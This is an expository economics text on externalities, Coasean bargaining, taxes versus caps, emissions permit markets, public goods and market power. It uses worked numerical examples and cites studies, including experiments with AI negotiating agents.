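Large numbers make bargaining harder, even if each conversation takes little effort. If the fishery were replaced by 400 households that each lose 5 cents per barrel, cutting output from 80 barrels to 60 would save each household $1, and together they would need to offer the co-operative at least $200. But a household gets the cleaner river whether or not it contributes, so each would rather let the others pay. If the households instead have the right to clean water, any one of them can refuse to sign until it gets most of the $1,800.

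In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, if *M* of *N* firms act as one, they take account of *M*/*N* of the harm, so a coalition of five out of ten still ignores half of it. The paper concludes that bargaining would fail even if negotiation were free. That conclusion partly depends on assuming that firms cannot observe how much their rivals automate, and Coase counted inspection among the costs of a bargain. But firms outside the coalition also benefit from its members' restraint, which would remain a problem even if contracts were easy to enforce.

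Private information can prevent a deal between just two parties. Suppose the co-operative has the right to pollute, and a cut of 20 barrels would save the fishery $400. The fishery thinks the cut is equally likely to cost the co-operative $200 or $320, and it can make only one offer. If it offers $320, the co-operative always accepts and the fishery gains $80. If it offers just over $200, the co-operative accepts half the time and the fishery then gains nearly $200, or about $100 on average. The fishery therefore makes the low offer, and half the time a worthwhile deal falls through.

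### Could AI agents make bargaining cheap?

*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents acting for people and firms could greatly reduce the cost of finding partners, negotiating, and writing and monitoring contracts. It mostly discusses digital markets such as online shopping and hiring, rather than pollution. In a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is already "collapsing" such costs.

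Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare open, partly because messages that cost almost nothing to send create an externality. If an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, employers receive far more of them and find it harder to pick the right person. A Pigouvian charge can reduce this kind of congestion. Cloudflare, a company that manages internet traffic, has introduced a feature that lets website owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages.

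Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, applies the idea to pollution in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines a delivery truck whose agent faces a higher price for driving down a street where a child has asthma, and either pays the residents or takes another route. If a factory wanted to emit more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price.

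Even when agents negotiate quickly, people can hold out for more money, so Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each resident privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into one offer. Krier argues that residents do best by entering their true minimum, because an inflated figure might prevent a deal and everyone receives the same price. But a resident can sometimes gain by exaggerating. Suppose three residents would accept $10, $20 and $60, and all must agree. The common price then has to be at least $60. If the third resident enters $80 and the developer is willing to pay $240 in total, all three get $80. Faster negotiation would not fix this, so the club needs better rules.

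Krier accepts that the state must still decide who starts with which rights and enforce the contracts. He also excludes catastrophic risks from the scheme, because someone who intends to release a pathogen is not a party to bargain with.

Experiments with AI negotiators have so far tested much simpler deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, in which a buyer who knew the state of demand bargained with a seller who didn't. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, before counting the cost of delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, and the delay reduced the surplus by 21–34%. This estimate of the loss depends on the assumed cost of each round, and Liang and Xu describe it as a stress test. For agents that exchange offers in seconds,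 the cost could be much lower.

The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Unequal agents may also divide the gains unequally. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that users with weaker agents lost significant amounts to stronger agents, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that agents performed poorly in asymmetric settings.

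The high rate of agreement is encouraging for deals between two parties. But Liang and Xu gave their agents the payoff formulas, whereas an agent bargaining over river pollution would first have to find out how much its owner values clean water. Their negotiations also didn't include third parties who could benefit without paying.

### A separate market for every harm

We can apply Arrow's 1969 idea of missing markets to the river by treating the waste that reaches each household as a separate good with its own price. If each of the 400 households charges 5 cents a barrel, a dye maker pays $20 a barrel in total, and the market settles at 60 barrels. With these extra markets, the first welfare theorem applies again.

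Arrow also explained why such markets would not be competitive. The waste from one dye maker to one household concerns nobody else, so that market has exactly one buyer and one seller, and neither has to take the price as given. Adding traders makes an ordinary market more competitive, but here it only creates more two-trader markets. Ten dye makers and 400 households would need 4,000 of them.

David Starrett found in 1972 that even if everyone took prices as given, there might be no price at which these markets balance. Suppose the fishery earns $1,600 a year from a clean river and loses $20 for each barrel of dye. At 80 barrels it closes, and further waste does it no harm. Suppose it can also sell permits to pollute at a market price. At $20 each, the co-operative wants 60 permits, but the fishery could close, sell a million permits and collect $20 million. The fishery wants to sell without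 limit at any price above zero. At zero it sells none, while the co-operative wants 80.

The cause is a failure of convexity, which the second welfare theorem requires. The fishery can have a full catch with a clean river or no catch with an extremely dirty one, but it can't have half the catch with half the waste. Once the river is dirty enough to close the fishery, cleaning up half the waste may not bring back any fish.

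A limit on the number of permits can solve the problem. If the fishery may sell at most 80, a price of $20 works, since each permit earns as much as the fishery loses in fish by selling it. If the limit is 200, the fishery would rather close and sell all 200 at any price above $8, and would sell none below $8. Supply then never matches what the co-operative wants. The market cannot choose a suitable limit, so somebody has to set one.

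The same shape can also mislead a government that sets taxes. If the fishery earns only $1,000 from a clean river, it closes at 50 barrels. A tax of $20 a barrel, which equals the harm each barrel does until the fishery closes, leads to 60 barrels and a closed fishery, for a total surplus of $2,000. Since the fishery closes anyway, dropping the tax would be better, because output would rise to 80 barrels and the surplus to $2,200. Coase had warned that such problems have to be examined "in total and at the margin".

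### A tax or a cap

With full information, a tax of $20 and a cap of 60 barrels lead to the same output. In 1974 Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the government must choose before it knows what production will be worth.

Suppose the value of every barrel changes by an unpredictable amount *θ*, which is zero on average. Let *x* be the number of barrels above 60. The net gain from another barrel is 20 − *bx* + *θ*, where *b* is how quickly the gain falls as output grows. The harm from another barrel is 20 + *hx*, where *h* is how quickly the harm rises. In the example so far, *b* is 1 and *h* is 0.

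1. Output is best where gain equals harm, at *x* = *θ*/(*b* + *h*).
2. A cap holds *x* at 0, so it misses the best output by *θ*/(*b* + *h*).
3. Under a tax of $20, firms produce until the net gain is $20, so *x* = *θ*/*b*. This misses the best output by *θ*/*b* − *θ*/(*b* + *h*), which simplifies to *hθ*/(*b*(*b* + *h*)).
4. Missing the best output by *m* barrels loses a triangle of surplus with area ½(*b* + *h*)*m*². The cap therefore loses *θ*²/(2(*b* + *h*)), and the tax loses *h*²/*b*² times as much.
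5. Subtract the tax's loss from the cap's, and write *σ*² for the average of *θ*². The expected advantage of the tax is

Δ = *σ*²(*b* − *h*) / (2*b*²).

The tax is better than the cap if *b* is larger than *h*, and worse if *h* is larger. Under a tax, output rises when dye is worth more and falls when it is worth less. These changes in output are useful when each extra barrel does about as much harm as the last, but damaging when the harm from each extra barrel climbs quickly. The table shows the result if *b* is 1 and *θ* is equally likely to be +$10 or −$10.

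| *h* | Best output | Output under the tax | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 or 50 | 70 or 50 | $0 | $50 |
| 1 | 65 or 55 | 70 or 50 | $25 | $25 |
| 2 | 63.3 or 56.7 | 70 or 50 | $66.70 | $16.70 |

Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the comparison unless it is correlated with *θ*. If neither policy adjusts when fish turn out to be worth more than expected, both lose the same amount on average.

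A threshold strengthens the case for a cap. Suppose each barrel does $20 of harm, but output above 65 barrels also kills the river, which does another $5,000 of damage. Under a tax of $20, output reaches 70 whenever demand is strong, so the expected damage from killing the river is $2,500 a year. A cap of 60 prevents this and loses only about $44 a year on average from being too strict or too loose. A tax of $25 would also keep output at or below 65, but only because *θ* never exceeds $10 in this example. If the government doesn't know how high demand could go, it can guarantee the river's survival with an enforced cap but not with a fixed tax.

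The government still needs an estimate of the harm to set either a tax or a cap. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, instead propose payments that depend on outcomes. A firm's payment would depend on how far its conduct departs from the market average and on a price tied to aggregate results that everyone can observe. The scheme is theoretical and would suit only harms that eventually show up in some public measure.

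### The American market in sulphur dioxide

In 1990 the United States Congress created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power stations that causes acid rain. The government capped total emissions, with a long-run target of about half their 1980 level, and gave out allowances to emit one ton each. A plant that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell allowances to one that couldn't, or save them for later. This market avoided Arrow's problem of markets with only two traders, because the allowances were interchangeable and many plants traded them. But Congress set the total, because the people who breathed the gas took no part in the trades.

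Chan, Chupp and colleagues, in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, compared what 761 coal-fired generating units did in 2002 under emissions trading with what they would have done under a uniform emission standard with the same total emissions. Trading cut the units' costs that year by $200 million and health damage by $170 million, in 1995 dollars.

The result is very different when trading is compared with a system in which each plant used its own allowances but could not trade them. In an earlier working-paper version of the study, Chan and colleagues estimated that health damage in 2002 was $2.4 billion higher with trading, in 2000 dollars. Plants west of the Mississippi had sold allowances to plants in the east, where more people lived downwind. The cap treated every ton the same, although a ton did more harm in some places. If a ton does $500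 of harm in the west and $2,000 in the east, each one-for-one trade from west to east adds $1,500 of harm. Requiring four western allowances for each eastern ton would prevent that increase.

Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, judge that the system performed well but point out several ironies. Congress wanted to reduce acid rain, but the main benefit was fewer deaths from the fine particles that sulphur dioxide forms in the air. Much of the low cost was due to the earlier, unrelated deregulation of the railways rather than to trading, because deregulation had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to power stations further east.

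According to Schmalensee and Stavins, the market collapsed after court decisions and the regulations that followed them. Federal law required states to control pollution that harmed their downwind neighbours, and a court held in 2008 that trading across state lines could not guarantee this. Regulators then restricted interstate trades, and the price of an allowance fell from more than $1,000 in 2005 to almost zero by 2012. Plants that had cut emissions early were left with saved allowances that hardly anybody needed.

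## Why do people and firms contribute too little to a public good?

People living downwind of the power stations could in principle have bought sulphur dioxide allowances and left them unused. But each buyer would have paid the full price for an improvement that millions of neighbours would have enjoyed for free.

The suite of AI safety tests becomes a public good once its builder publishes the files, and it then poses the same problem. Suppose it costs $12 million to build and is worth $9 million to developer A, $5 million to developer B and $2 million to developer C. Its total value is $16 million, so building it would add $4 million to total surplus. But even A would lose $3 million by building it alone, so no developer will build it alone.

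Keeping the suite a club good may not solve the problem. Suppose a testing firm charges every developer the same fee for access. At $9 million, only A buys and the firm collects $9 million. At $5 million, A and B buy and it collects $10 million. At $2 million, all three buy and it collects $6 million. No single fee covers the cost.

### Adding up what everyone would pay

Samuelson gave the condition for an efficient supply of a public good in 1954. With a private good such as rice, each person chooses how much to buy, and efficiency requires the last sack each person buys to be worth its cost to that person. Everyone gets the same quantity of a public good, so efficiency requires the values they all put on the last unit to add up to its cost.

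Suppose the three developers could add modules to the suite at $1 million each. If the first module is worth $600,000, $300,000 and $200,000 to them, it passes the test, because the values add up to $1.1 million. If the second is worth $900,000 to the three developers together, they should stop at one.

Bergstrom (1993) points out in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* that the condition assumes raising the money does no damage of its own. If a government paid for the suite with a tax on wages, some people would work less. If each dollar of revenue cost the economy another 40 cents in this way, the real cost of the suite would be $16.8 million, which is more than it is worth.

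### Lindahl's personal prices

In 1919, the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging each person their own price for a public good, equal to what the last unit is worth to them. At those prices, everyone wants the same quantity. For the test suite, one set of Lindahl prices divides the $12 million in proportion to value, so A pays $6.75 million, B pays $3.75 million and C pays $1.5 million, and all three are better off.

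Someone must first find out how much each participant values the good. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993) describes one method, in which participants write down what they would pay for various amounts, and the centre then picks the amount and charges them according to their answers. The table shows what each developer can gain by understating its value if the other two are honest and the agency builds the suite whenever the reported values total at least $12 million.

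| | True value | Bill if honest | Best false report | Bill after the false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | $9m | $6.75m | $5m | $5m |
| **B** | $5m | $3.75m | $1m | $1m |
| **C** | $2m | $1.5m | $0 | $0 |

If all three make these false reports, the total is $6 million and the agency doesn't build the suite.

If the developers knew each other's values, they could settle on reports of $7 million, $4 million and $1 million. This is a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who reported less would lose the suite. All three reporting zero is also an equilibrium, because none of them values the suite enough to pay the full $12 million alone. Many other equilibria get the suite built, and each developer prefers one in which the others pay more. When they don't know each other's values, each has to guess how little it can report without losing the suite.

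Adding participants reduces the incentive to misreport in a double auction, but not with a public good. A rice buyer who bids too low in an auction may get no rice. With a public good, a larger group makes any one report less likely to decide whether the good gets built, while a low report still reduces that participant's bill. Some mechanisms remove the incentive to report a low value, but they have other drawbacks.

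### How large the shortfall is

The suite is all or nothing, but parties can supply many public goods, such as published safety research, in any amount. Suppose *N* parties each gain *b* from every unit that anyone supplies, and supplying *g* units costs a party *cg*²/2. Each extra unit then costs about *cg*, which rises as the party supplies more.

1. A party that considers only its own gain stops where the next unit costs as much as it is worth to that party. This is where *cg* = *b*, so *g* = *b*/*c*.
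2. The next unit is worth *b* to each of the *N* parties, or *Nb* in total. The efficient contribution is where *cg* = *Nb*, so *g* = *Nb*/*c*.
3. Each party therefore gives 1/*N* of the efficient amount. Total surplus is *N*²*b*²/*c* − *Nb*²/(2*c*) when they act separately and *N*³*b*²/(2*c*) at the efficient level. The first divided by the second is (2*N* − 1)/*N*².

| Parties | Contribution, as a share of the efficient amount | Surplus, as a share of the possible total |
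|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 56% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% |

Total supply still grows in proportion to the size of the group, so a hundred parties supply fifty times as much as two. The efficient supply grows much faster, because a larger group has more contributors and each contribution helps more people. A Pigouvian subsidy of (*N* − 1)*b* per unit, equal to the benefit to everyone else, would close the gap.

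### When government spending changes nothing

In this model, nobody responds to what others give, because an extra unit is always worth *b*. Usually the value of an extra unit falls as the supply grows, so people give less when others give more.

Suppose Anil and Bala, the two farmers from earlier sections, each have $60 and share an irrigation canal. Each farmer's satisfaction is the square root of the product of the money he keeps and the total the two spend on the canal. Each therefore gives until the money he keeps equals the total spent on the canal. In equilibrium, each gives $20 and keeps $40, and the canal gets $40. The efficient total is $60, with each giving $30.

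If the government moves $10 from Anil to Bala, Anil gives $10 and Bala gives $30. The canal still gets $40 and each still keeps $40. The transfer has no effect because Anil's choices depend on his own money plus whatever Bala gives, and that sum is $80 both before the transfer ($60 + $20) and after it ($50 + $30).

Peter Warr discovered this neutrality result in 1983. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) extended it in *On the private provision of public goods*, showing that small transfers among contributors leave the supply unchanged, while larger ones can change who contributes and so change the supply. If the government moves $30 from Anil to Bala, Anil stops giving, Bala gives $45 of his $90, and the canal gets more than before. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that the result holds only if no one loses more than he was contributing.

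By the same reasoning, if the government takes $10 from each farmer and spends the $20 on the canal, each farmer cuts his own gift by $10, so public money crowds out private money dollar for dollar. Private giving stops at a tax of $20 each, and only a higher tax increases total spending on the canal. A tax of $30 each raises that total to the efficient $60.

A subsidy for gifts also fails if it comes out of the same canal budget. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision (2017)*, a set of lecture notes, shows that the subsidy rate doesn't affect how much the farmer gives. If Anil gives a dollar and gets 30 cents back, the government has 30 cents less to spend on the canal, so he pays 70 cents for 70 cents' worth of canal, the same price as before. But if each farmer agrees to pay half of whatever the other gives, both want total canal spending of $60. Each dollar spent on the canal then costs each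 farmer 50 cents, which is his Lindahl price. Faias and colleagues credit this kind of cross-subsidy to Varian.

These results fit poorly with how people give in practice. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) showed that in this model the share of people who contribute falls towards zero as the population grows, whereas in reality donations come from a broad public. He concluded that people must have other motives. One is "warm glow", the satisfaction of having given something oneself. Paying a tax doesn't provide that satisfaction, so taxpayers with this motive reduce their gifts by less than the tax. Barbieri and Malueg also show that when people don't know each other's circumstances, a dollar of public spending can crowd out less than a dollar of private giving, exactly a dollar, or more. The full crowding-out result is therefore a reason to expect that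 public spending may reduce private giving, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

### When one party pays for everyone

If the test suite were worth $13 million to developer A, A would build it alone and the other two would use it without paying. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if one member gains enough from a public good to pay its whole cost.

A privileged group can still get too little of a good that can be supplied in any amount. Suppose a landowner with $90 shares the canal with ten farmers who have $30 each, and all have the same tastes as Anil and Bala. The landowner spends $45 on the canal and the farmers spend nothing, although the efficient total is $195.

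Taking money from the poor can then help everyone. If each farmer gives the landowner $1, he has $100 and spends $50 on the canal. Each farmer's satisfaction rises from about 36.7 to 38.1, and the landowner's from 45 to 50. No farmer would do this alone, because his dollar would add only 50 cents to the canal. Faias and colleagues describe the general result that redistribution to a contributor can be a Pareto improvement. Taxing everyone and spending the money directly on the canal could do much more, but only after the tax had replaced the landowner's whole gift.

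In experiments by Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames that Ledyard reviews, groups invested substantially more when one member stood to gain more from the good than it cost. Participants put about 57% of their resources into the shared project on average, but only 41% without those who could have paid for it alone.

### Pumps, walls and forecasts

So far, only the sum of the contributions has mattered. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that contributions can also combine in other ways. The amount everyone gets can depend on only the smallest contribution or only the largest. Hirshleifer (1985) writes the first case as *X* = min *xᵢ* in *From weakest-link to best-shot*.

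Suppose three landowners on an island want protection from floods. They can install pumps, whose capacities add up. They can each build a stretch of sea wall, and the water will come in over the lowest stretch. Or they can each forecast storms, and only the best forecast will be useful. Each unit of protection is worth $6,000 to each landowner, and supplying *g* units of effort costs a landowner 500*g*² dollars.

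| | Protection if they act separately | Efficient protection | Surplus if they act separately | Efficient surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pumps (sum)** | 18 | 54 | $270,000 | $486,000 |
| **Sea wall (weakest link)** | Anything from 0 to 6 | 6 | $0 to $54,000 | $54,000 |
| **Forecast (best shot)** | 6 | 18 | $90,000 | $162,000 |

With pumps, each landowner installs 6 units, a third of the efficient 18. Agreeing on a target isn't enough, because each would gain by installing less than his share, so they need a subsidy or an enforceable rule.

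No landowner can free-ride on the sea wall. If he builds lower than his neighbours, he reduces his own protection, so he will match their height up to 6. But if they build nothing, he has no reason to build either. Every common height from 0 to 6 is an equilibrium, so the landowners only need to coordinate on the highest, and a public announcement could be enough for that.

This changes if one landowner has soft ground and must pay three times as much for the same height. He stops at 2, and the other two have no reason to go higher. The efficient height is now 3.6. Extending his wall that far would leave him $3,840 worse off, while each neighbour would gain $5,120. If they pay him $2,500 each, all three benefit, whereas spending that money on their own walls would gain them nothing.

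With the forecast, one landowner spends $18,000 to produce 6 units and the other two use it. Each would rather use someone else's forecast than pay for one, so they may all wait for somebody else to start. If all three produce their own, they spend $54,000 in total on forecasts no better than one of them could have made. They do best to fund a single forecaster together to produce 18 units, which costs $162,000, or $54,000 each, and is worth $108,000 to each of them.

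The sea wall's good prospects depend on the landowners knowing each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg found in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function* that when contributors know only their own costs, there are still several equilibria and even the best is inefficient. A landowner who suspects that soft ground makes building expensive for his neighbour will build his own section lower, since any extra height might be wasted.

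Harrison and Hirshleifer compared all three cases in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. As predicted, people rode free least when the smallest contribution set the level of the public good and most when the largest one did. But the participants took turns contributing, which makes coordination easier, just as a landowner who can see his neighbour's finished wall knows what height to match.

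### What people do in the laboratory

In a typical experiment that Ledyard describes, four students each get $5 and can privately put any part of it in an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar in the envelope returns 50 cents to every student, including the one who gave it. A student who cares only about money gives nothing, even though each student would take home $10 if all four gave everything. In practice, groups contribute $8 to $12 of their $20, with some students giving all their money and others giving none.

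In experiments with repeated rounds, people usually give less to a public good over time. Mark Isaac, Kenneth McCue and Charles Plott had groups of mostly ten people pay for a public good, with each extra unit worth less to each person than the last. Groups earned 50% of the possible total in the first round but only 9% by the fifth. In a later experiment by Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas, contributions fell from 51% of people's tokens to 37% over ten rounds.

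The second experiment also varied group size and the private return from giving. Each cell shows the average share of tokens that people contributed.

| | 30 cents back per dollar given | 75 cents back per dollar given |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups of 4** | 19% | 57% |
| **Groups of 10** | 33% | 59% |

People gave much more when it cost them less, and larger groups gave no less than small ones. Isaac, Walker and Williams tested groups of up to 100 in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* and also found that larger groups did not generally do worse. These results suggest that many people give partly because of how much good their contribution does for others, which grows with group size in these games. They don't refute the 1/*N* result, because it describes selfish parties.

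The reason for the decline is less clear. People may be learning that it pays to give nothing, or they may be withholding money to punish those who gave little. Ledyard stresses that the results are sensitive to the design of the experiment. He lists twelve design choices in the envelope game, from the students' sex to whether they may talk, and at least one experimenter has found a significant effect on giving for each. These experiments did not test firms, so it is also uncertain how well the results apply to them. A firm whose managers answer to shareholders may behave more like a student in the last round than in the first.

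In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let people punish free riders directly. They put 112 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round. Every token put into the common project paid 0.4 tokens to each group member. In half of the rounds, students could see what the others had given and then assign them penalty points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. Some students kept the same partners for ten rounds, while others joined a new random group each round.

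| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing groups, all rounds** | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| **Changing groups, last round** | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| **Fixed groups, all rounds** | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| **Fixed groups, last round** | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Selfish players would never pay to punish anyone, and in the last round they have no later cooperation to encourage by contributing. Yet in that round, 82.5% of students in fixed groups gave all their tokens when punishment was possible, whereas 53% gave nothing when it wasn't. Penalties were heaviest for students whose contributions fell furthest below the others' average. In fixed groups, a student who gave at least 14 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points on average, losing about two-thirds of that round's earnings.

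Frequent punishment is wasteful, so the system works best when the threat alone keeps people contributing. Each extra token contributed creates 0.6 tokens of surplus, and a fixed group gains about 23 tokens a round from its higher contributions. If one member assigns three punishment points to another who has earned 25 tokens, the target loses 7.5 tokens and the punisher loses 4, which wipes out half of the group's gain for that round.

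The effect of punishment also depends on the targets being unable to retaliate. Nikiforakis repeated the experiment but let people punish those who had punished them. Contributions then fell about as fast as they did without any punishment, in both fixed and changing groups.

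## What changes when a few agents hold most of the power?

The dye makers in the river example were too small to affect the price of dye. A large dye maker has a reason to produce less, because every extra barrel it sells lowers the price of all its other barrels. The lower output hurts people who buy dye but helps the fishery downstream.

In 1838 the French mathematician Augustin Cournot modelled competition among a few sellers. Each firm chooses its output, treating its rivals' output as fixed, and the price adjusts until buyers take all of it. As before, dye sells for 100 − *Q* dollars a barrel when total output is *Q* barrels, and each barrel costs $20 to make and does $20 of harm to the fishery.

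1. If a firm making *q* barrels adds one more, it earns the price of that barrel, 100 − *Q*, but loses about $1 on each of the other *q*. It therefore expands until 100 − *Q* − *q* = 20.
2. *N* identical firms make *Q*/*N* barrels each. Putting this in place of *q* gives *Q* = 80*N*/(*N* + 1).
3. The efficient output is 60 barrels, and the net value of another barrel falls by $1 with each barrel made. An output of *Q* therefore loses a triangle of surplus with area ½(*Q* − 60)².
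4. A tax of *t* dollars a barrel raises each firm's cost to 20 + *t*, so output becomes *N*(80 − *t*)/(*N* + 1). This equals 60 when *t* = 20 − 60/*N*.

| Sellers | Barrels without a tax | Surplus lost without a tax | Surplus lost with a tax of $20 | Best tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $200 | $450 | −$40 |
| 2 | 53.3 | $22 | $200 | −$10 |
| 3 | 60 | $0 | $113 | $0 |
| 6 | 68.6 | $37 | $37 | $10 |
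| 10 | 72.7 | $81 | $15 | $14 |
| Very many | 80 | $200 | $0 | Almost $20 |

A single seller makes too little dye, and a competitive industry makes too much. Either outcome costs society $200 compared with the best level of output. With exactly three sellers, the two errors cancel out and the industry produces that level.

### Taxing a polluting monopolist

James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that a Pigouvian tax can do harm when the polluter is a monopolist. In this example, a $20 tax cuts the monopolist's output from 40 barrels to 30 and raises the lost surplus from $200 to $450. An online teaching page, *Monopoly + Negative Externalities*, summarises his idea as a monopolist imposing two external costs, pollution and restricted output. The best tax corrects for both. It equals the $20 of harm minus 60/*N*, where *N* is the number of sellers and 60/*N* is the amount a firm would lose through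 lower prices if it sold one more barrel at the efficient output. The standard $20 tax does more good than harm only if there are at least seven sellers.

A negative tax is a subsidy, and few governments would want to pay a polluting monopolist $40 a barrel. The subsidy would cost $2,400 a year and add only $200 of surplus, while raising the money would waste $960 if each dollar of revenue costs the economy another 40 cents, as in the previous section's example. A price ceiling of $40 would also lead to 60 barrels, without a subsidy, because the monopolist could no longer raise the price by producing less.

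Buchanan's result assumes that the monopolist can reduce pollution only by making less dye. If it can also install the $5 filter from the earlier example, a $20 tax on the waste from each barrel will lead it to do so. Output then falls from 40 barrels to 37.5, but total surplus rises from $1,600 to about $2,109 because the fish survive.

The dye industry illustrates the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. If an economy can't meet one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting the others may make things worse. Breaking the monopoly into many small firms without taxing them leaves the loss at $200. Taxing the monopoly without breaking it up raises the loss to $450. Only the two policies together bring it to zero.

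*Second‐Best Theory* (2017), a survey, describes early studies of whether to apply the usual efficiency rules in one sector when others were distorted. Arnold Harberger later built such distortions into cost–benefit analysis. A government can still work out the best tax if it knows the number of sellers, but the corrected rule requires an estimate of market power in addition to the estimate of harm that Pigou's rule requires.

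### Electricity in California

Market power is usually hard to measure because firms keep their costs secret. California's electricity market was an exception because regulators had collected technical data on each power station before the state restructured the industry in the late 1990s. *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) uses these data to estimate what electricity would have cost from June 1998 to October 2000 if all the generating companies had been price takers.

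For each hour, they ranked the available plants by running cost and found the cost of the most expensive plant needed to meet demand. That is the price at which price takers would have sold. They simulated each hour 100 times with random plant breakdowns and compared the result with the actual price.

Market power accounted for 25% of spending on wholesale electricity in the summer of 1998 and 50% in the summer of 2000. The summer bill rose from $2.04 billion in 1999 to $8.98 billion in 2000. Of this increase, 21% came from higher production costs and 20% from the extra profit that owners of cheap plants would have made even as price takers. The other 59%, about $4.1 billion, came from increased market power.

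In July 1999 the largest owner of fossil-fuel plants in California's electricity market had only about 17% of the fossil-fuel capacity. Borenstein and colleagues explain how companies with such small shares can still have market power. Most customers paid fixed retail prices, so they had no reason to use less power in an expensive hour, and storing electricity was extremely costly. Suppose a city needs 100 units of power at any price and eleven companies can supply 9.5 units each. Any ten of them can supply only 95, so the eleventh can charge whatever it likes for the last five units, although it has only 9% of capacity. If demand falls to 80 units, the other ten can meet it and the eleventh loses its market power. In California, too, prices were close to the competitive level in the low-demand months of the first two years. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2000) had earlier estimated, in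 *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, that market power raised the cost of power purchases by about 16% overall, even though they found little sign of it through most of the winter and spring of 1999.

Much of the $4.1 billion was a transfer from electricity buyers to generating companies rather than lost surplus. Consumption barely changed, so the immediate waste came mainly from companies holding back cheap plants while rivals ran more expensive ones.

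The price estimates also include failures unrelated to market power, such as confusion among traders. Mansur, in *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets*, argues that the common method overstates the lost surplus because it ignores production constraints, which make costs non-convex. A plant that is slow to start may have to keep running through an hour in which it loses money. In the market covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, the common method put production costs 13 to 21 percent above the competitive level. Mansur's criticism casts more doubt on estimates of lost surplus than on the finding that generators could raise prices.

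### A dominant firm in a permit market

Market power can also distort the markets that governments create to deal with pollution. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) analyses a permit market with one dominant firm and many price takers.

Suppose a large power company emits 60 tons of a gas and many small ones together emit another 60. The government issues 60 permits, each allowing one ton of emissions. For the large company, cutting the first ton costs $1, the second $2 and so on, and the small companies as a group have the same costs. The cheapest plan is for each side to cut 30 tons, at a total cost of $930. If no company could influence the permit price, trade would lead to this plan at a price of $30 per permit, regardless of who received the permits at first.

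The large company knows it can move the price. If it ends up with *e* permits, it must cut 60 − *e* tons. The small companies then have 60 − *e* permits and must cut *e* tons, so the price is *e* dollars. If the government gives the large company *E* permits, the company's total cost is (60 − *e*)²/2 + *e*(*e* − *E*), which is lowest at *e* = 20 + *E*/3.

| Permits given to the large company | Permits it holds after trading | Price | Total cost of cutting emissions |
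|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | $20 | $1,000 |
| 30 | 30 | $30 | $900 |
| 60 | 40 | $40 | $1,000 |

If the company starts with no permits, it buys too few to keep the price low, and if it starts with all 60, it sells too few to keep the price high. Chavez and Stranlund (2003) summarise Hahn's result as showing that the final distribution of emissions always depends at least partly on who receives the permits at the start. To avoid the loss, the government would have to give the dominant firm exactly the number of permits it would choose to hold. That requires knowing the firm's costs, and one attraction of a permit market was that the government wouldn't need to know them.

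Market power does limited harm in this case. The cap still holds total emissions at 60 tons. If the company had no permits and couldn't buy any, it would have to spend $1,800 to cut all 60 tons itself. Trade saves $800 of the possible $900. The damage can be greater if the dominant firm competes with the small ones in another market, because it may then buy permits it doesn't need in order to raise their costs.

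### Being paid not to sell

A seller can have power over firms that don't want to buy anything. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, studied sales in which a bidder suffers if a rival gets the item. Suppose an inventor can license a patent to one of two competing firms. The licence would raise the winner's profit by $10 million and cut the loser's by $30 million.

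In an ordinary auction, each firm would pay up to $40 million, because winning brings a gain of $10 million and avoids a loss of $30 million. The winner pays $40 million, and both firms end up $30 million worse off than if the patent had never existed.

The inventor can earn more by charging both firms to keep the patent off the market. If both firms take part in its offer, each pays $30 million and neither gets the licence. If only one takes part, that firm gets the licence for $10 million. If neither does, nothing happens. The inventor then takes $1 million off each price so that each firm strictly prefers to take part. The table shows firm A's gain or loss, then firm B's, in millions of dollars.

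| | B takes part | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes part** | −29, −29 | 1, −30 |
| **A stays out** | −30, 1 | 0, 0 |

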